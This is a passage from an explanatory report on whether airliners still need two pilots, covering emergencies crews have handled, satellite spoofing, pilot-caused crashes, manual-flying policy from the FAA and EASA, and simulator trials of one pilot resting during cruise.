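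The crew of Qantas flight 32 had more time and a harder problem. The Airbus A380 was climbing out of Singapore on 4 November 2010, with 469 people on board, when a turbine disc burst in one engine. Fragments cut wiring and damaged the hydraulics and fuel tanks. The aircraft's monitoring system produced dozens of fault messages, each with its own procedure, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through them near the airport.

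Some procedures no longer suited the aircraft. The crew declined to follow messages telling them to move fuel between tanks, because they did not know the state of the fuel system. Their landing software at first produced no result for an aircraft with so many faults. The runway was dry, so they removed the entries that applied only to wet runways, and the program then calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. They also tested how the aircraft handled before committing to the landing, and nobody was hurt.

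The autopilot flew the A380 for much of the Qantas 32 emergency, but the automation of the time could not determine which messages to disregard or detect that a calculation had failed because of an assumption that did not apply. The flight had five pilots in the cockpit, because the captain was undergoing a routine check and the pilot conducting the check was also being assessed, so it is weaker evidence of what an ordinary crew of two would have managed.

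The working group lists similar cases. After a missile disabled the hydraulics of a DHL freighter over Baghdad in 2003, the crew steered it back to the runway with engine power alone. In 2008 both engines of a British Airways 777 lost thrust just before landing at Heathrow, and the crew kept the wings level until the plane hit the ground short of the runway. Everyone on both aircraft survived.

In cases like these, no checklist fitted the whole situation. People the working group interviewed thought such failures might be becoming more common, because manufacturers cannot test every combination of faults in closely connected systems. The group gives no count to confirm this. A list of famous rescues can't provide one, because it leaves out similar emergencies that ended badly.

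### When the aircraft is wrong about where it is

Crews now report many cases of a newer problem, the spoofing of satellite navigation with false signals. Some of the sharp rise in reports since 2023 may come from crews who have learned to recognise and report spoofing, but the hazard is real. In September 2023, crews flying over Iraq began to describe false signals that corrupted their aircraft's whole navigation system, and some had to ask controllers for headings to fly.

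A false position can affect several aircraft systems. The flight management computer may steer towards the wrong place. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, so it may warn the crew to climb away from a mountain that is not there. On some aircraft, false signals also corrupt the inertial system, which tracks position from the aircraft's own motion and should be an independent check. False time signals can disrupt other equipment, such as data links.

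When satellite signals are spoofed, pilots can cross-check against ground beacons, ask controllers for their radar position, or switch the satellite input off. Pilots were checking navigation data long before spoofing. The working group found, for example, that some holding patterns stored in navigation databases were wrong and that crews were expected to catch them. But interference also makes pilots a less reliable fallback, because a crew that has heard several false terrain warnings may hesitate at a real one. The NASA simulator study also found that pilots were out of practice at navigating without the flight management computer.

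Interference can give the same false information to several working systems at once. An aircraft without pilots would have to detect the false signals itself and have enough other sensors to keep flying without those signals. Engineers can build both capabilities, which would also benefit piloted aircraft, but until airliners have them, interference is a reason to keep pilots.

### Harm that begins with the pilots

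On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The captain could not get back in because the door was built to keep hijackers out. The autopilot, which was working correctly, flew the A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

French investigators found that the co-pilot had acted deliberately. Investigators in Mozambique reached the same conclusion about the captain of LAM flight 470, which crashed in Namibia in 2013 and killed 33 people. The world's airlines flew more than a billion hours from 2013 to 2025, so these two crashes alone give a rate of between one and two per billion hours. Two events are too few for a precise rate, but this estimate is above the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, so regulators would not certify a component that failed so often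 with the same result. Removing pilots would remove this danger from the cockpit, but anyone who could command the aircraft from the ground would need similar safeguards.

Pilots can also become unable to fly. Usually only one falls ill, and the other lands the aircraft. In February 2024, the first officer of a Lufthansa A321 lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit, and the aircraft flew for about ten minutes with nobody in control. The autopilot kept it steady until the captain returned and diverted to Madrid. On Helios Airways flight 522 in 2005, the crew missed a wrongly set pressurisation switch and then misread the warning. Lack of oxygen incapacitated them, and the autopilot followed the route until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died. An automatic landing system like those now fitted to some small aircraft might have saved them, if it had detected that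 the crew was incapacitated.

Fatigue is far more common than either. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, commissioned a survey answered by about 7,200 European pilots. As Daleo (2026) reports in *Survey*, more than three-quarters had experienced microsleeps, which last a few seconds, while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The association found no improvement since 2023. Many pilots said they flew while fatigued and feared punishment if they reported it.

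The survey may overstate the problem, since tired pilots had more reason to answer it and a union federation has an interest in stricter limits on working hours. It also doesn't give a rate per flight. If each pilot flew 30 flights in those four weeks and three-quarters of pilots had at least one microsleep, as few as one flight in 40 could have been affected. Most microsleeps probably have no consequences because the autopilot is flying and the other pilot is awake. They matter if something fails at that moment or if both pilots are asleep, and the published figures don't show how often that happens. The main harm from fatigue is therefore that it makes pilots a less dependable fallback, although a tired crew can also cause an accident on a flight where everything else is working.

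The crash of Air India flight 171 cannot yet be counted for or against pilots. The Boeing 787 crashed seconds after takeoff from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. According to The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026), the interim finding was that the switches supplying fuel to the engines had moved to CUTOFF, and that the crew tried to restart the engines too late. India's investigators published that finding in July 2025. In the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The investigators have not said who or what moved the switches.

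Later reports have made this less clear. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) presented a government statement as clearing the switch lock on the aircraft that crashed. The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) instead linked Boeing's test to a defect that a pilot had reported on a different flight, in February 2026. The second account is more specific. If it is right, the test is not evidence about the switches on flight 171.

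On 18 November 2026 the government told India's Supreme Court that the investigation of the Air India crash in Ahmedabad was in its final stage, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). The court was hearing a petition from the captain's father for an independent inquiry. The next day the court allowed two more weeks, according to IANS's *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe nearing completion* (2026). IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, so whether this crash is attributed to the pilots would change their share of that year's total by an eighth.

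### What "human error" leaves out

The usual argument for removing pilots relies on the percentage of accidents attributed to human error. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* cites analyses that implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and FAA research slides from 2013 name pilot error as a primary factor in 66–75%. These figures measure different things because "human" can include controllers and maintenance engineers, and being implicated is a looser standard than being a primary factor. Even if the highest figure were right and referred only to pilots, removing them wouldn't necessarily prevent 80% of accidents.

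The label covers both accidents that crews caused and failed rescues such as Turkish Airlines 1951. In a hypothetical set of ten accidents, investigators attribute eight to pilots, who caused three and failed to stop five. Without pilots, those three would not happen, but the other seven would, along with every accident that crews averted over the same period. If crews averted four, the total would rise from ten to eleven.

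A machine doing the pilots' work would also make some errors. People would still design, program and maintain it, and their mistakes can lead to accidents, as design flaws contributed to those of the 737 MAX. Removing the crew would replace some pilot errors with design errors, which are present in every aircraft of the type.

The working group raised a more practical objection. It found that labeling events "pilot error" discourages investigators from asking what produced the error, such as a confusing display or pressure to save time. If the inquiry stops there, the industry may remove the pilot without fixing what caused the error.

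### How close the records come to a net figure

The records can't supply every term in the break-even model, but they do set some limits. The rate of fatal accidents that only pilots cause can't exceed the rate of all fatal accidents, which has recently been about 0.07 per million flight hours. Including the deliberate crashes that IATA leaves out would hardly change that total. The two confirmed deliberate crashes set a rough minimum of somewhat under 0.002 per million flight hours, so the maximum is about 40 times the minimum.

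The accidents that pilots prevent are harder to count, but the observed flights can be used to estimate how many would offset the ones they cause. With one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights and a malfunction on one flight in five, crews deal with malfunctions on about 1.1 million flights for each fatal accident. Even if pilots caused every fatal accident, they would still make flying safer overall if they prevented more than one for every 1.1 million flights with malfunctions. Any accidents they prevent when handling storms, rerouting and false navigation signals would add to that benefit. The calculation combines observations from before 2013 with accident rates from 2021–2025, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

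Today's airliners pass that test easily because they are built to rely on a crew. An aircraft designed to fly without a crew would handle many of the same malfunctions itself, and the fraction it could not handle might be above or below one in 1.1 million. An observer in today's cockpit can record that a crew dealt with a malfunction, but not whether a crewless aircraft would have dealt with it too.

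## Regulators' push for more manual flying

Regulators have a reason to keep pilots able to fly by hand as long as airliners depend on their crews. Since 2013, American and European regulators have urged airlines to give pilots more practice at manual flying. Almost all of this is advice, though US law requires airlines to train pilots in certain manual manoeuvres, mostly in simulators. Regulators let airlines decide how much pilots fly by hand with passengers on board.

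### Advice, then a training rule

In June 1996 a human factors team at the FAA published a review of how crews worked with modern cockpits. The FAA later said the team had found weaknesses in crews' management of automation and in their situation awareness. The review did not require airlines to do anything.

In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert on manual flying, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). The agency reported that manual handling errors had increased, based on an analysis of ordinary flights, incidents and accidents, but it gave no figures. It warned that constant use of the autopilot could make pilots worse at recovering an aircraft quickly, and it encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low. Such alerts only make recommendations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a bulletin that April, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*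 (2013), and its recommendations were not mandatory either.

That September, the working group that had studied accidents and observed flights put manual flying first among its 18 recommendations. According to SKYbrary's list, the group wanted pilots to have opportunities to practise, airlines to train and test the skill directly, and company policies to support both.

The FAA went beyond advice in November 2013 with a new training rule. The background was the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop at Buffalo, New York. The aircraft slowed during a night approach and stalled, and the crew did the opposite of what a stall recovery requires. All 49 people on board died. An FAA official, Rob Burke, told FlightGlobal in 2017 that the crash was "the straw that broke the camel's back". The rule requires airlines to train pilots to:

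- fly a departure and an arrival by hand;
- fly slowly, just above the speed at which the stall warning starts;
- keep control when the airspeed readings are unreliable;
- prevent stalls and recover from them;
- prevent upsets, which are unsafe conditions that can lead to loss of control, and recover from them;
- recover from a bounced landing.

Some of these fill gaps that have shown up in accidents and experiments. False airspeed readings, for instance, misled nearly every pilot in the NASA simulator study. The FAA also changed how pilots learn to recover from a stall. Instructors used to teach them to add power and lose as little height as possible. Pilots now learn to reduce the angle of attack first, which deals with the stall itself, and to accept a reasonable loss of height.

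### The inspector general's audit

Members of Congress asked the US Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the department's agencies, to examine how well the FAA oversaw pilots' training in automation and manual flying. The inspector general's office published its findings in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Its auditors visited nine airlines, picked at random from 81, and the FAA offices that supervised them.

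Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. The wording resembled the FAA's own advice, but the airline's senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so in practice the policy came close to a ban. Because the sample was only nine airlines, the true share that discouraged manual flying could have been anywhere from a few percent to more than half.

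Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time, but the auditors found no industry-wide analysis to support the estimate. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. The FAA had not determined whether its 2013 alert had led to more manual flying.

The auditors learned little from training records either. None of the initial simulator programmes they reviewed set an amount of time for manual flying. Only 5 of 19 simulator training plans mentioned pilot monitoring, and FAA inspectors did not know how to assess it beyond listening for pilots' calls to each other. One pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf said most of them "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake. A pilot could therefore pass without showing much manual skill.

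The inspector general asked the FAA to develop measures of how well pilots monitor, which airlines could use to train and evaluate them, and standards for judging whether pilots got enough manual training. The FAA agreed to define the monitoring pilot's duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training. On manual flying, it pointed to the 2013 rule, which added manoeuvres that airlines did not have to teach until 2019. The inspector general replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew those manoeuvres would be enough, and left both recommendations open.

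The next year, the FAA issued a longer alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), which was still only a recommendation. It encouraged airlines to let pilots occasionally hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, and potentially an entire flight.

### The 2022 circular on flightpath management

The FAA's most detailed guidance is *Flightpath Management*, an advisory circular it issued in November 2022 and lists as active. The circular's contents "do not have the force and effect of law". An airline can follow it to satisfy the training regulations, or propose another way. Some of the manoeuvres are compulsory, however, because the regulations require them.

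Flightpath management means planning, controlling and checking the aircraft's path and energy. Energy here is roughly the combination of speed and height, and the Asiana crew at San Francisco ran short of both. The FAA wants each pilot, including the one monitoring, to be "fully capable" of flying the desired path manually. It defines "fully capable" as having the knowledge, skills and ability to do so.

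The circular treats manual flying as mental work as well as handling the controls. A pilot who turns by hand to join a landing beam has to combine speed, height, bank and distance in his head while talking to the other pilot and to controllers. According to the FAA, accident and incident reports show a pattern of pilots making manual errors in abnormal situations because of weak cognitive skills. This fits the simulator experiments, in which pilots' manual control held up better than their ability to work out what was wrong.

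The FAA therefore criticises familiar tests, such as a hand-flown approach with one engine out, because pilots know them too well for the results to show much about their skill. It suggests exercises that demand more planning, such as a visual approach that starts 20 miles out with no flight director, no autothrust and no guidance from controllers. It also wants instructors to run each exercise to the end. If the trim runs away, for example, the pilots should take control, diagnose the fault, work through the checklists and land the damaged aircraft. Stopping after the memorised steps would leave out most of what a real crew would have to do.

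Much of the rest is advice on monitoring and automation. If the automation does something unintended, the pilot flying should control the path, and the pilot monitoring should check the path before helping to correct the settings. Otherwise both pilots can end up studying the automation while nobody watches the aircraft. The FAA also knows of accidents and incidents in which the monitoring pilot took over at a critical moment, the startled colleague did not switch roles, and neither pilot monitored. It wants crews to practise changing roles, including when the captain has to give up control.

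The FAA also says airlines should train pilots to catch wrong entries in the flight management computer. Pilots missed 44% of the errors in one sample, according to a 2015 IATA document that the FAA cites. The agency accepts that airlines cannot train for every malfunction, but it wants pilots to recognise the effects of partial failures, including sensor failures.

For flights with passengers on board, the FAA advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying and let the captain decide whether to take them. It warns against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. The caution about quotas is reasonable because researchers have not established how much practice a pilot needs. But without a required amount, an airline can follow the advice in full and still have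 pilots who hardly ever fly by hand.

### Choosing when to practise

The FAA lists what a crew should consider before switching off the autopilot: weather and terrain, the time of day, the pilots' physical and mental state, their experience, the traffic, the condition of the aircraft and what controllers are likely to ask them to do. However, high-altitude cruise and some precise arrival routes require the autopilot.

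Suppose a crew has three flights in one day. The first arrives on a clear morning at a quiet airport. The pilot flying switches off the autopilot, flight director and autothrust at 10,000 feet and flies the rest by hand. The two pilots have agreed beforehand when to do this and what would make them switch the automation back on, as IATA recommends. At midday they fly into a busy hub with thunderstorms nearby. The pilot monitoring needs to watch the weather and the radio, so they leave the autopilot on until they are lined up with the runway. The evening weather is good again, but they have been on duty for ten hours, so they keep the flight director on and hand-fly only the last few miles.

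Each of these choices is sensible, but together they mean the crew gets most of its practice when flying is easiest. Crews based at busy airports with poor weather might get very little practice, and so might long-haul pilots. Long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns, but only one pilot at a time can fly a takeoff or landing. The FAA wants airlines to make sure those extra pilots regularly spend time at the controls.

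Flying with passengers has some advantages over simulator practice. Sunjoo Advani, a training consultant, calls simulators "fantastic tools" but considers them very forgiving. According to *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), the aviation training publisher Halldale's report of a talk he gave, real flights also build confidence and involve changing weather and traffic, fatigue and surprises. Pilots also fly real flights much more often than they train in simulators.

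A simulator is the only reasonable place to practise stalls, failed instruments or runaway trim. It is also the only place to practise manual flying at cruising altitude, where the aircraft handles differently in the thin air and the rules normally require the autopilot. Yet IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), based on a survey of pilots, found that airlines seldom train this phase in the simulator. The autopilot on Qantas 72 disconnected during cruise, and a pilot who regularly hand-flies approaches in good weather may never have practised manual flying at that altitude.

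Some airlines have added simulator time separate from testing. FlightGlobal reported in 2017 that Ryanair let its pilots book a fixed-base training device, choose a lesson and practise with a colleague, usually with no instructor present. Emirates gave its pilots half an hour of demanding manual approaches, some without the flight director. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) welcomed such schemes but argued that simulator practice alone was not enough and that pilots should practise daily on ordinary flights.

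### How much manual flying airlines allow

IATA's survey is the largest on the subject, with 5,650 pilots from around the world. Of the 5,241 who answered a question about their airline's policy, 36% said that it allowed and supported manual flying without any limitations. The answers varied greatly by region:

| Region | Pilots who answered | Said their airline set no limitations |
|---|---|---|
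| Europe | 1,584 | 57% |
| North America | 222 | 55% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 697 | 38% |
| Africa | 195 | 38% |
| North Asia | 111 | 31% |
| Asia Pacific | 1,020 | 29% |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 67 | 25% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1,346 | 13% |

The worldwide figure depends heavily on who replied. Pilots in the Middle East and North Africa gave a quarter of the answers, and without them the figure would be 44%. North American pilots gave only 4% of the answers, although the FAA has pushed this policy hardest. The survey counted pilots rather than airlines, so pilots at one large airline could have given many of the answers for their region.

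IATA asked pilots to describe their airline's policy on manual flying and let them choose more than one description. Of the 4,044 who answered, only 13% said their airline encouraged manual flying with no restrictions beyond the regulator's. 58% said their airline encouraged it when weather, traffic and workload allowed, much as the FAA advises. But 31% said their airline's policy was to engage the autopilot as soon as possible after takeoff and disengage it as late as possible on approach.

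Pilots may not feel free to fly manually even when written policy allows it. Some told IATA that they avoided manual flying because flight data monitoring (FDM) might pick up a deviation and get them into trouble. One wrote that "FDM is used to punish pilots", and that crews at the airline used the autopilot from 200 feet after takeoff to 500 feet before landing. IATA recommends monitoring manual flying without punishing pilots. In 2025, Advani presented a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (Halldale gives both numbers). Their comments described the same fear, and 30% said they knew little about how well their pilots could fly manually.

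Pilots' own estimates are not a reliable measure of how much they practice flying by hand. In a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study cited by the DOT Office of Inspector General, 80% of 30 experienced pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Using only basic instruments, the pilots averaged 3.2 for takeoffs and 2.4 for holding patterns on a scale where 4 met the FAA's standard. They may have flown by hand less than they said, or they may have usually followed a flight director, which would have given them little practice at flying without one.

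### The risk of practising with passengers

The main objection to this policy is that an airline would give up some safety on ordinary flights to prepare for rare ones. According to FlightGlobal, European airlines that allow manual flying have seen more unstable approaches in their flight data, including approaches flown too high or too fast, and more missed approaches. In 2017 they generally preferred extra simulator time. European advice was to assess the risk at each airport before approving manual approaches there, and not to switch off the flight director and autothrust along with the autopilot.

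The FAA replies that crews can choose flights on which manual flying adds little risk, and Burke gave Oklahoma City in good weather as an example. IFALPA likewise wants captains to decide, without interference from airlines or regulators. The disagreement is partly geographic, since much of Europe has worse weather and more crowded airspace than most of the United States. It may be better for pilots to fly a poor approach on a clear day, with a colleague watching and the autopilot available, than to discover after a failure at night that they are out of practice.

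Comparing the accidents that manual flying practice prevents with those it causes would settle the argument. As a rough example, suppose that pilots unexpectedly have to take over and fly by hand once in every million flights, and that regular practice raises their chance of avoiding an accident from 80% to 90%. Practice would then prevent 0.1 accidents per million flights. If crews practised on one flight in five, they would make 200,000 practice flights in that million, so the policy would make flying safer overall only if practice caused fewer than one extra accident per 2 million practice flights. An airline with 500,000 flights a year would make 100,000 practice flights a year, and at the break-even rate it would expect one such accident in 20 years.

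These figures are invented, but real rates are probably also too low for a single airline to measure, so airlines look at unstable approaches instead. Few of these end in accidents, and they show only the risks of practice. Practice helps when the automation hands control to the pilots, which happens too rarely to show up in the same data.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

EASA revised its bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, in June 2025. The agency refers airlines to the FAA's circular but distances itself from the suggestion that pilots might fly extensively by hand in normal operations. It wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise, write the conditions into their manuals and use flight data to watch for larger or more frequent deviations. European airlines' policies still varied, with some requiring full automation except for takeoff and landing and others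 encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. EASA decided that the problem did not justify a binding safety directive.

ICAO, which sets international standards, also studied the subject after the FAA asked it to act on declining manual skills, according to AVweb's *FAA Wants Action On Declining Pilot Skills*. An ICAO panel found problems with how airlines treat manual and automated flight in training and in service. The United States and IFALPA cited that study in *Supporting Enhancements in Pilot Competence*, a paper they submitted to ICAO's 2025 assembly. In it, they objected to ICAO's competency-based training, in which instructors grade pilots against a list of general abilities. They argued that no trial had compared it with conventional training and no data showed it to be as good. Of the 67 countries that answered a 2023 ICAO survey, 52% had not adopted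 competency-based training at all.

American rules on manual flying do not appear to be getting stricter. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists six proposed rules between 6 July and 14 September 2026, on subjects such as medical standards and emergency medical kits, and none concerns manual flying. In October the agency proposed criteria for certifying Embraer's automatic takeoff system (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*). If an airline used the system on most flights, its pilots would lose some of the manual flying that the FAA has encouraged for more than a decade, and the airline would have to replace it elsewhere.

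### Whether the policy has worked

Regulators have not shown that their advice has improved handovers or prevented accidents. It is also unclear how far airlines have followed it. The FAA drew up a questionnaire, *SAFO Survey for Training*, to ask airlines how they had responded to the 2017 alert. The answers could show whether airlines had changed their policies, but not whether their pilots had become better at taking over.

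Burke pointed out in 2017 that no airliner had crashed in America through loss of control since the Colgan accident. That was encouraging but open to interpretation, because such crashes were already rare and airlines did not yet have to train all the new manoeuvres. The next such crash came in February 2019, when an Atlas Air cargo 767 dived into a bay near Houston, killing all three people on board. The NTSB found that after the go-around mode came on by accident, the first officer became disoriented and pushed the nose down.

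IATA reported in 2020 that loss-of-control accidents had become less frequent worldwide, although they remained the leading cause of fatal accidents. Better training and newer aircraft with envelope protection may each have contributed, but the overall rate does not show the effect of either one.

The skills problem also seems to persist. Advani's team examined flight data from one airline outside Europe and found that 25–30% of pilots began using a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, when an airliner normally needs little. The landings that followed were not necessarily bad, and data from one airline are weak evidence about others. But the weakness appeared even though the pilots had chosen when to take over and nothing had failed.

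A controlled trial would give a clearer answer than accident rates. An airline could give half its pilots extra manual flying for a year, leave the others on their usual schedule, and then test both groups with the same unannounced handover in a simulator. It could also compare the two groups' approaches on ordinary flights during that year to help measure the risk that worries European airlines.

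## Trials of flying with fewer pilots

Practice may keep pilots useful as the fallback, but it does not settle how many a cockpit needs. When airlines removed the flight engineer, two-pilot jets had already been flying for years, so investigators could compare accident records. No such record exists for single-pilot airliners, so researchers have had to rely on simulators, medical data and experience with much smaller aircraft.

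### How the third crew member left

Early jets such as the Boeing 707 and 727 carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots at a panel of gauges and switches for the engines, fuel, electricity and cabin pressure. Until the mid-1960s, an American rule required a third cockpit crew member on airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. The FAA then replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload, and the Douglas DC-9 and Boeing 737 entered service with two-pilot cockpits. Pilots' unions objected, and some American airlines flew their 737s with three people in the cockpit for years to avoid a dispute with them.

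The dispute peaked when manufacturers designed larger aircraft for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the biggest American pilots' union, threatened to strike, and in 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force. It considered accident records, workload and the design of the new cockpits. In July it concluded that safety did not justify adding a third crew member, and the union accepted the result. Boeing, which had started building the 767 with an engineer's station, converted the early aircraft to two-pilot cockpits.

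The comparison of accident records was observational, and two-pilot jets tended to be smaller and to fly shorter routes, but it drew on some fifteen years of airline service. Removing the flight engineer was also easier to compensate for than removing one of the two pilots, as manufacturers now propose. Designers automated most of the engineer's monitoring, and the two remaining pilots could still check each other, which a single pilot could not do.

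Today's rules still use the workload test from the 1960s. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) explain in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* that European certification standards for large aircraft require a crew large enough to control the flight path, avoid collisions, navigate, communicate, manage the systems and make command decisions without excessive workload. The standards do not specify two pilots, but a separate operating rule requires two on commercial flights in jets. Before one pilot could fly these jets commercially, regulators would have to change that rule, and a manufacturer would have to show that one person could do all of the work.

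### The proposal to let one pilot sleep

Manufacturers have started with a smaller step called extended minimum crew operations (eMCO). With no third pilot on board, the two pilots on a long flight would take turns sleeping during cruise, leaving one at the controls. Both would be in their seats for takeoff and landing.

EASA used European Union research money to commission a study of flying with fewer pilots from a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR that included its German counterpart, DLR. In the main report, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, published in June 2025, Zon and Roelen (2025) asked whether eMCO could provide a level of safety equivalent to flying with two pilots on duty throughout. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed a large number of pilots and ran two simulator experiments, then worked through more than twenty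 situations that a crew might meet in cruise.

The study assumed a rest period of 150 minutes, from when the resting pilot stops work until he is back on duty. That includes time to wake up, recover and hear what has happened. The period can begin only if the autopilot is on, the aircraft has no serious fault and the crew foresees no trouble with weather or airspace. If something serious goes wrong, the pilot flying calls the other back early.

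Airline pilots already spend short periods alone at the controls. European rules let one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control. One pilot is also alone whenever the other goes to the toilet. The proposal would make these periods several times longer and plan the flight's staffing around them.

### Waking up to an engine fire

People are often groggy and slow just after waking, a state called sleep inertia. According to Zon and Roelen, earlier research found effects lasting up to 35 minutes. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) tested what this would mean in an Airbus A320 simulator in Germany.

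The researchers planned to have ten crews fly twice, once with an interrupted rest and once without, but in ten months they recruited only five crews, who each flew once. Pilots received travel expenses but no pay, had to arrive at three in the morning, and were asked to help with research on a subject many of them disliked. Those who flew had slept for about three and a half hours beforehand.

The simulated flight went from Munich to Cape Verde. The captain always flew, and the first officer slept in a reclined cockpit seat with electrodes on his face to record his sleep. For three crews, controllers announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, and the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later an engine caught fire. The other two crews completed the full rest period and faced the same closure and fire about 40 minutes later.

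| Average time from the fire warning, in minutes | Two crews, rested pilot awake for about an hour | Three crews, rested pilot just woken |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust of the burning engine reduced to idle | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fire button pressed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First extinguisher fired | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second extinguisher fired | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Fire procedure cleared from the display | 2.3 | 6.1 |

Fischer and colleagues concluded that waking had not slowed the crews. Most of the difference in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes over a step that is not urgent. But one of the three first officers who had just woken did not think himself fit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work. That crew kept up its speed only because the captain could manage alone, so its speed is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

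The test was also mild. The two pilots whose sleep the researchers managed to record slept for an average of 38 minutes and woke from light sleep in the morning. Waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably impair pilots more. The researchers measured speed, although earlier studies suggest that sleep inertia affects accuracy more. With five crews, they did not attempt a statistical test. The result does not overturn the earlier research or show how a crew would handle a problem that needed judgement rather than a checklist.

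The captains who stayed at the controls may be as much of a concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One said that in an emergency the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the groggy one. The captains had slept little, and the experiment did not allow them the coffee or food they would normally use to stay alert. No crew flew the same trip with both pilots on duty, so the researchers could not separate the effects of flying alone from those of a long, early shift.

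### A sick passenger and failing hydraulics

A second experiment looked at workload and decisions. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) describe how nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Each pilot received €500. This time the captain rested and the more junior pilot flew. The captains did not sleep but waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar, and everyone knew that something would interrupt the rest.

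In the first scenario, on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger. Over the next 25 minutes he lost consciousness, recovered, and then became critically ill, while the weather closed Lisbon, the most obvious place to land. Four pilots called the captain back after the first or second report, and the other five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing. Calling early usually kept the workload down, because the captain heard the later reports himself and could share the planning. Some pilots said that on a real flight they would have waited longer, because waking the captain without good reason would disrupt the rest schedule.

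The second scenario, from Munich to San Francisco, was harder. One hydraulic system overheated over the Atlantic, and a second failed as the captain returned to his seat. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots flying rated the mental demand while they were alone at a median of 7.9, compared with 3.0 for the medical case. Two rated it 10 and two rated it 0. All nine carried out the hydraulic procedures correctly. Several pointed out that the A350's autopilot kept working throughout and the same failures would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

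The experiments produced several mistakes of the sort a second pilot exists to catch:

- One pilot chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. The crew found the error only when the captain was back and they went through the decision together.
- Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed because a second alarm sounded.
- In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying decided on a diversion without waiting for the captain to resume duty. The crews later changed four of those decisions.

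Waiting for the captain also had a drawback. One pilot kept flying towards Iceland so that the captain could take part in the decision, even though the aircraft was displaying an instruction to land as soon as possible and the British airports were getting further away.

Three crews also left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, which made every nearby runway look too short and pointed them to London, about an hour away. Niedermeier and Buch could not tell whether the crews had forgotten it or wanted an extra margin. The experiment also cannot show that any of these mistakes came from flying alone, because two-pilot crews overlook things too and no crew flew the scenarios with two pilots on duty from the start. In the Lisbon case, though, the captain's return clearly led to the correction.

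To protect against sleep inertia, the captain was supposed to spend the first 15 minutes after the call observing and being briefed, without touching anything or joining in decisions. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain broke this rule, usually to help with landing calculations or the choice of airport. Pilots called the rule artificial. These captains were wide awake, so they had some reason to ignore it, but a captain who had been asleep would feel the same urge to help. Zon and Roelen warn that people judge their own recovery poorly and may think they are fit before they are.

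### Noticing that the only pilot is ill

If one of two pilots collapses, the other takes over. If a pilot is partly incapacitated, perhaps confused by lack of oxygen or too tired to think clearly, the other may notice odd inputs, sweating or closing eyes, and can ask a question.

Complete incapacitation is rare. Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management*, give a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours, from FAA research on American airline pilots. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite the same research for a rate of 0.45 per 10 million hours. They also count 51 cases on scheduled American flights in the 1980s, which would have taken more than a billion flight hours at that rate, so the higher rate is almost certainly right.

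Lesser impairment seems to be far more common than medical incapacitation. The researchers surveyed European pilots through airlines and unions in late 2023 and kept 6,300 responses. On average, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would occur in about one rest period in 200, compared with roughly one in 900,000 for medical incapacitation. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, many pilots counted fatigue, and pilots who had a bad experience or disliked the proposal had more reason to answer. Even if the true rate were several times lower, it could still be hundreds of times higher than the rate of medical incapacitation.

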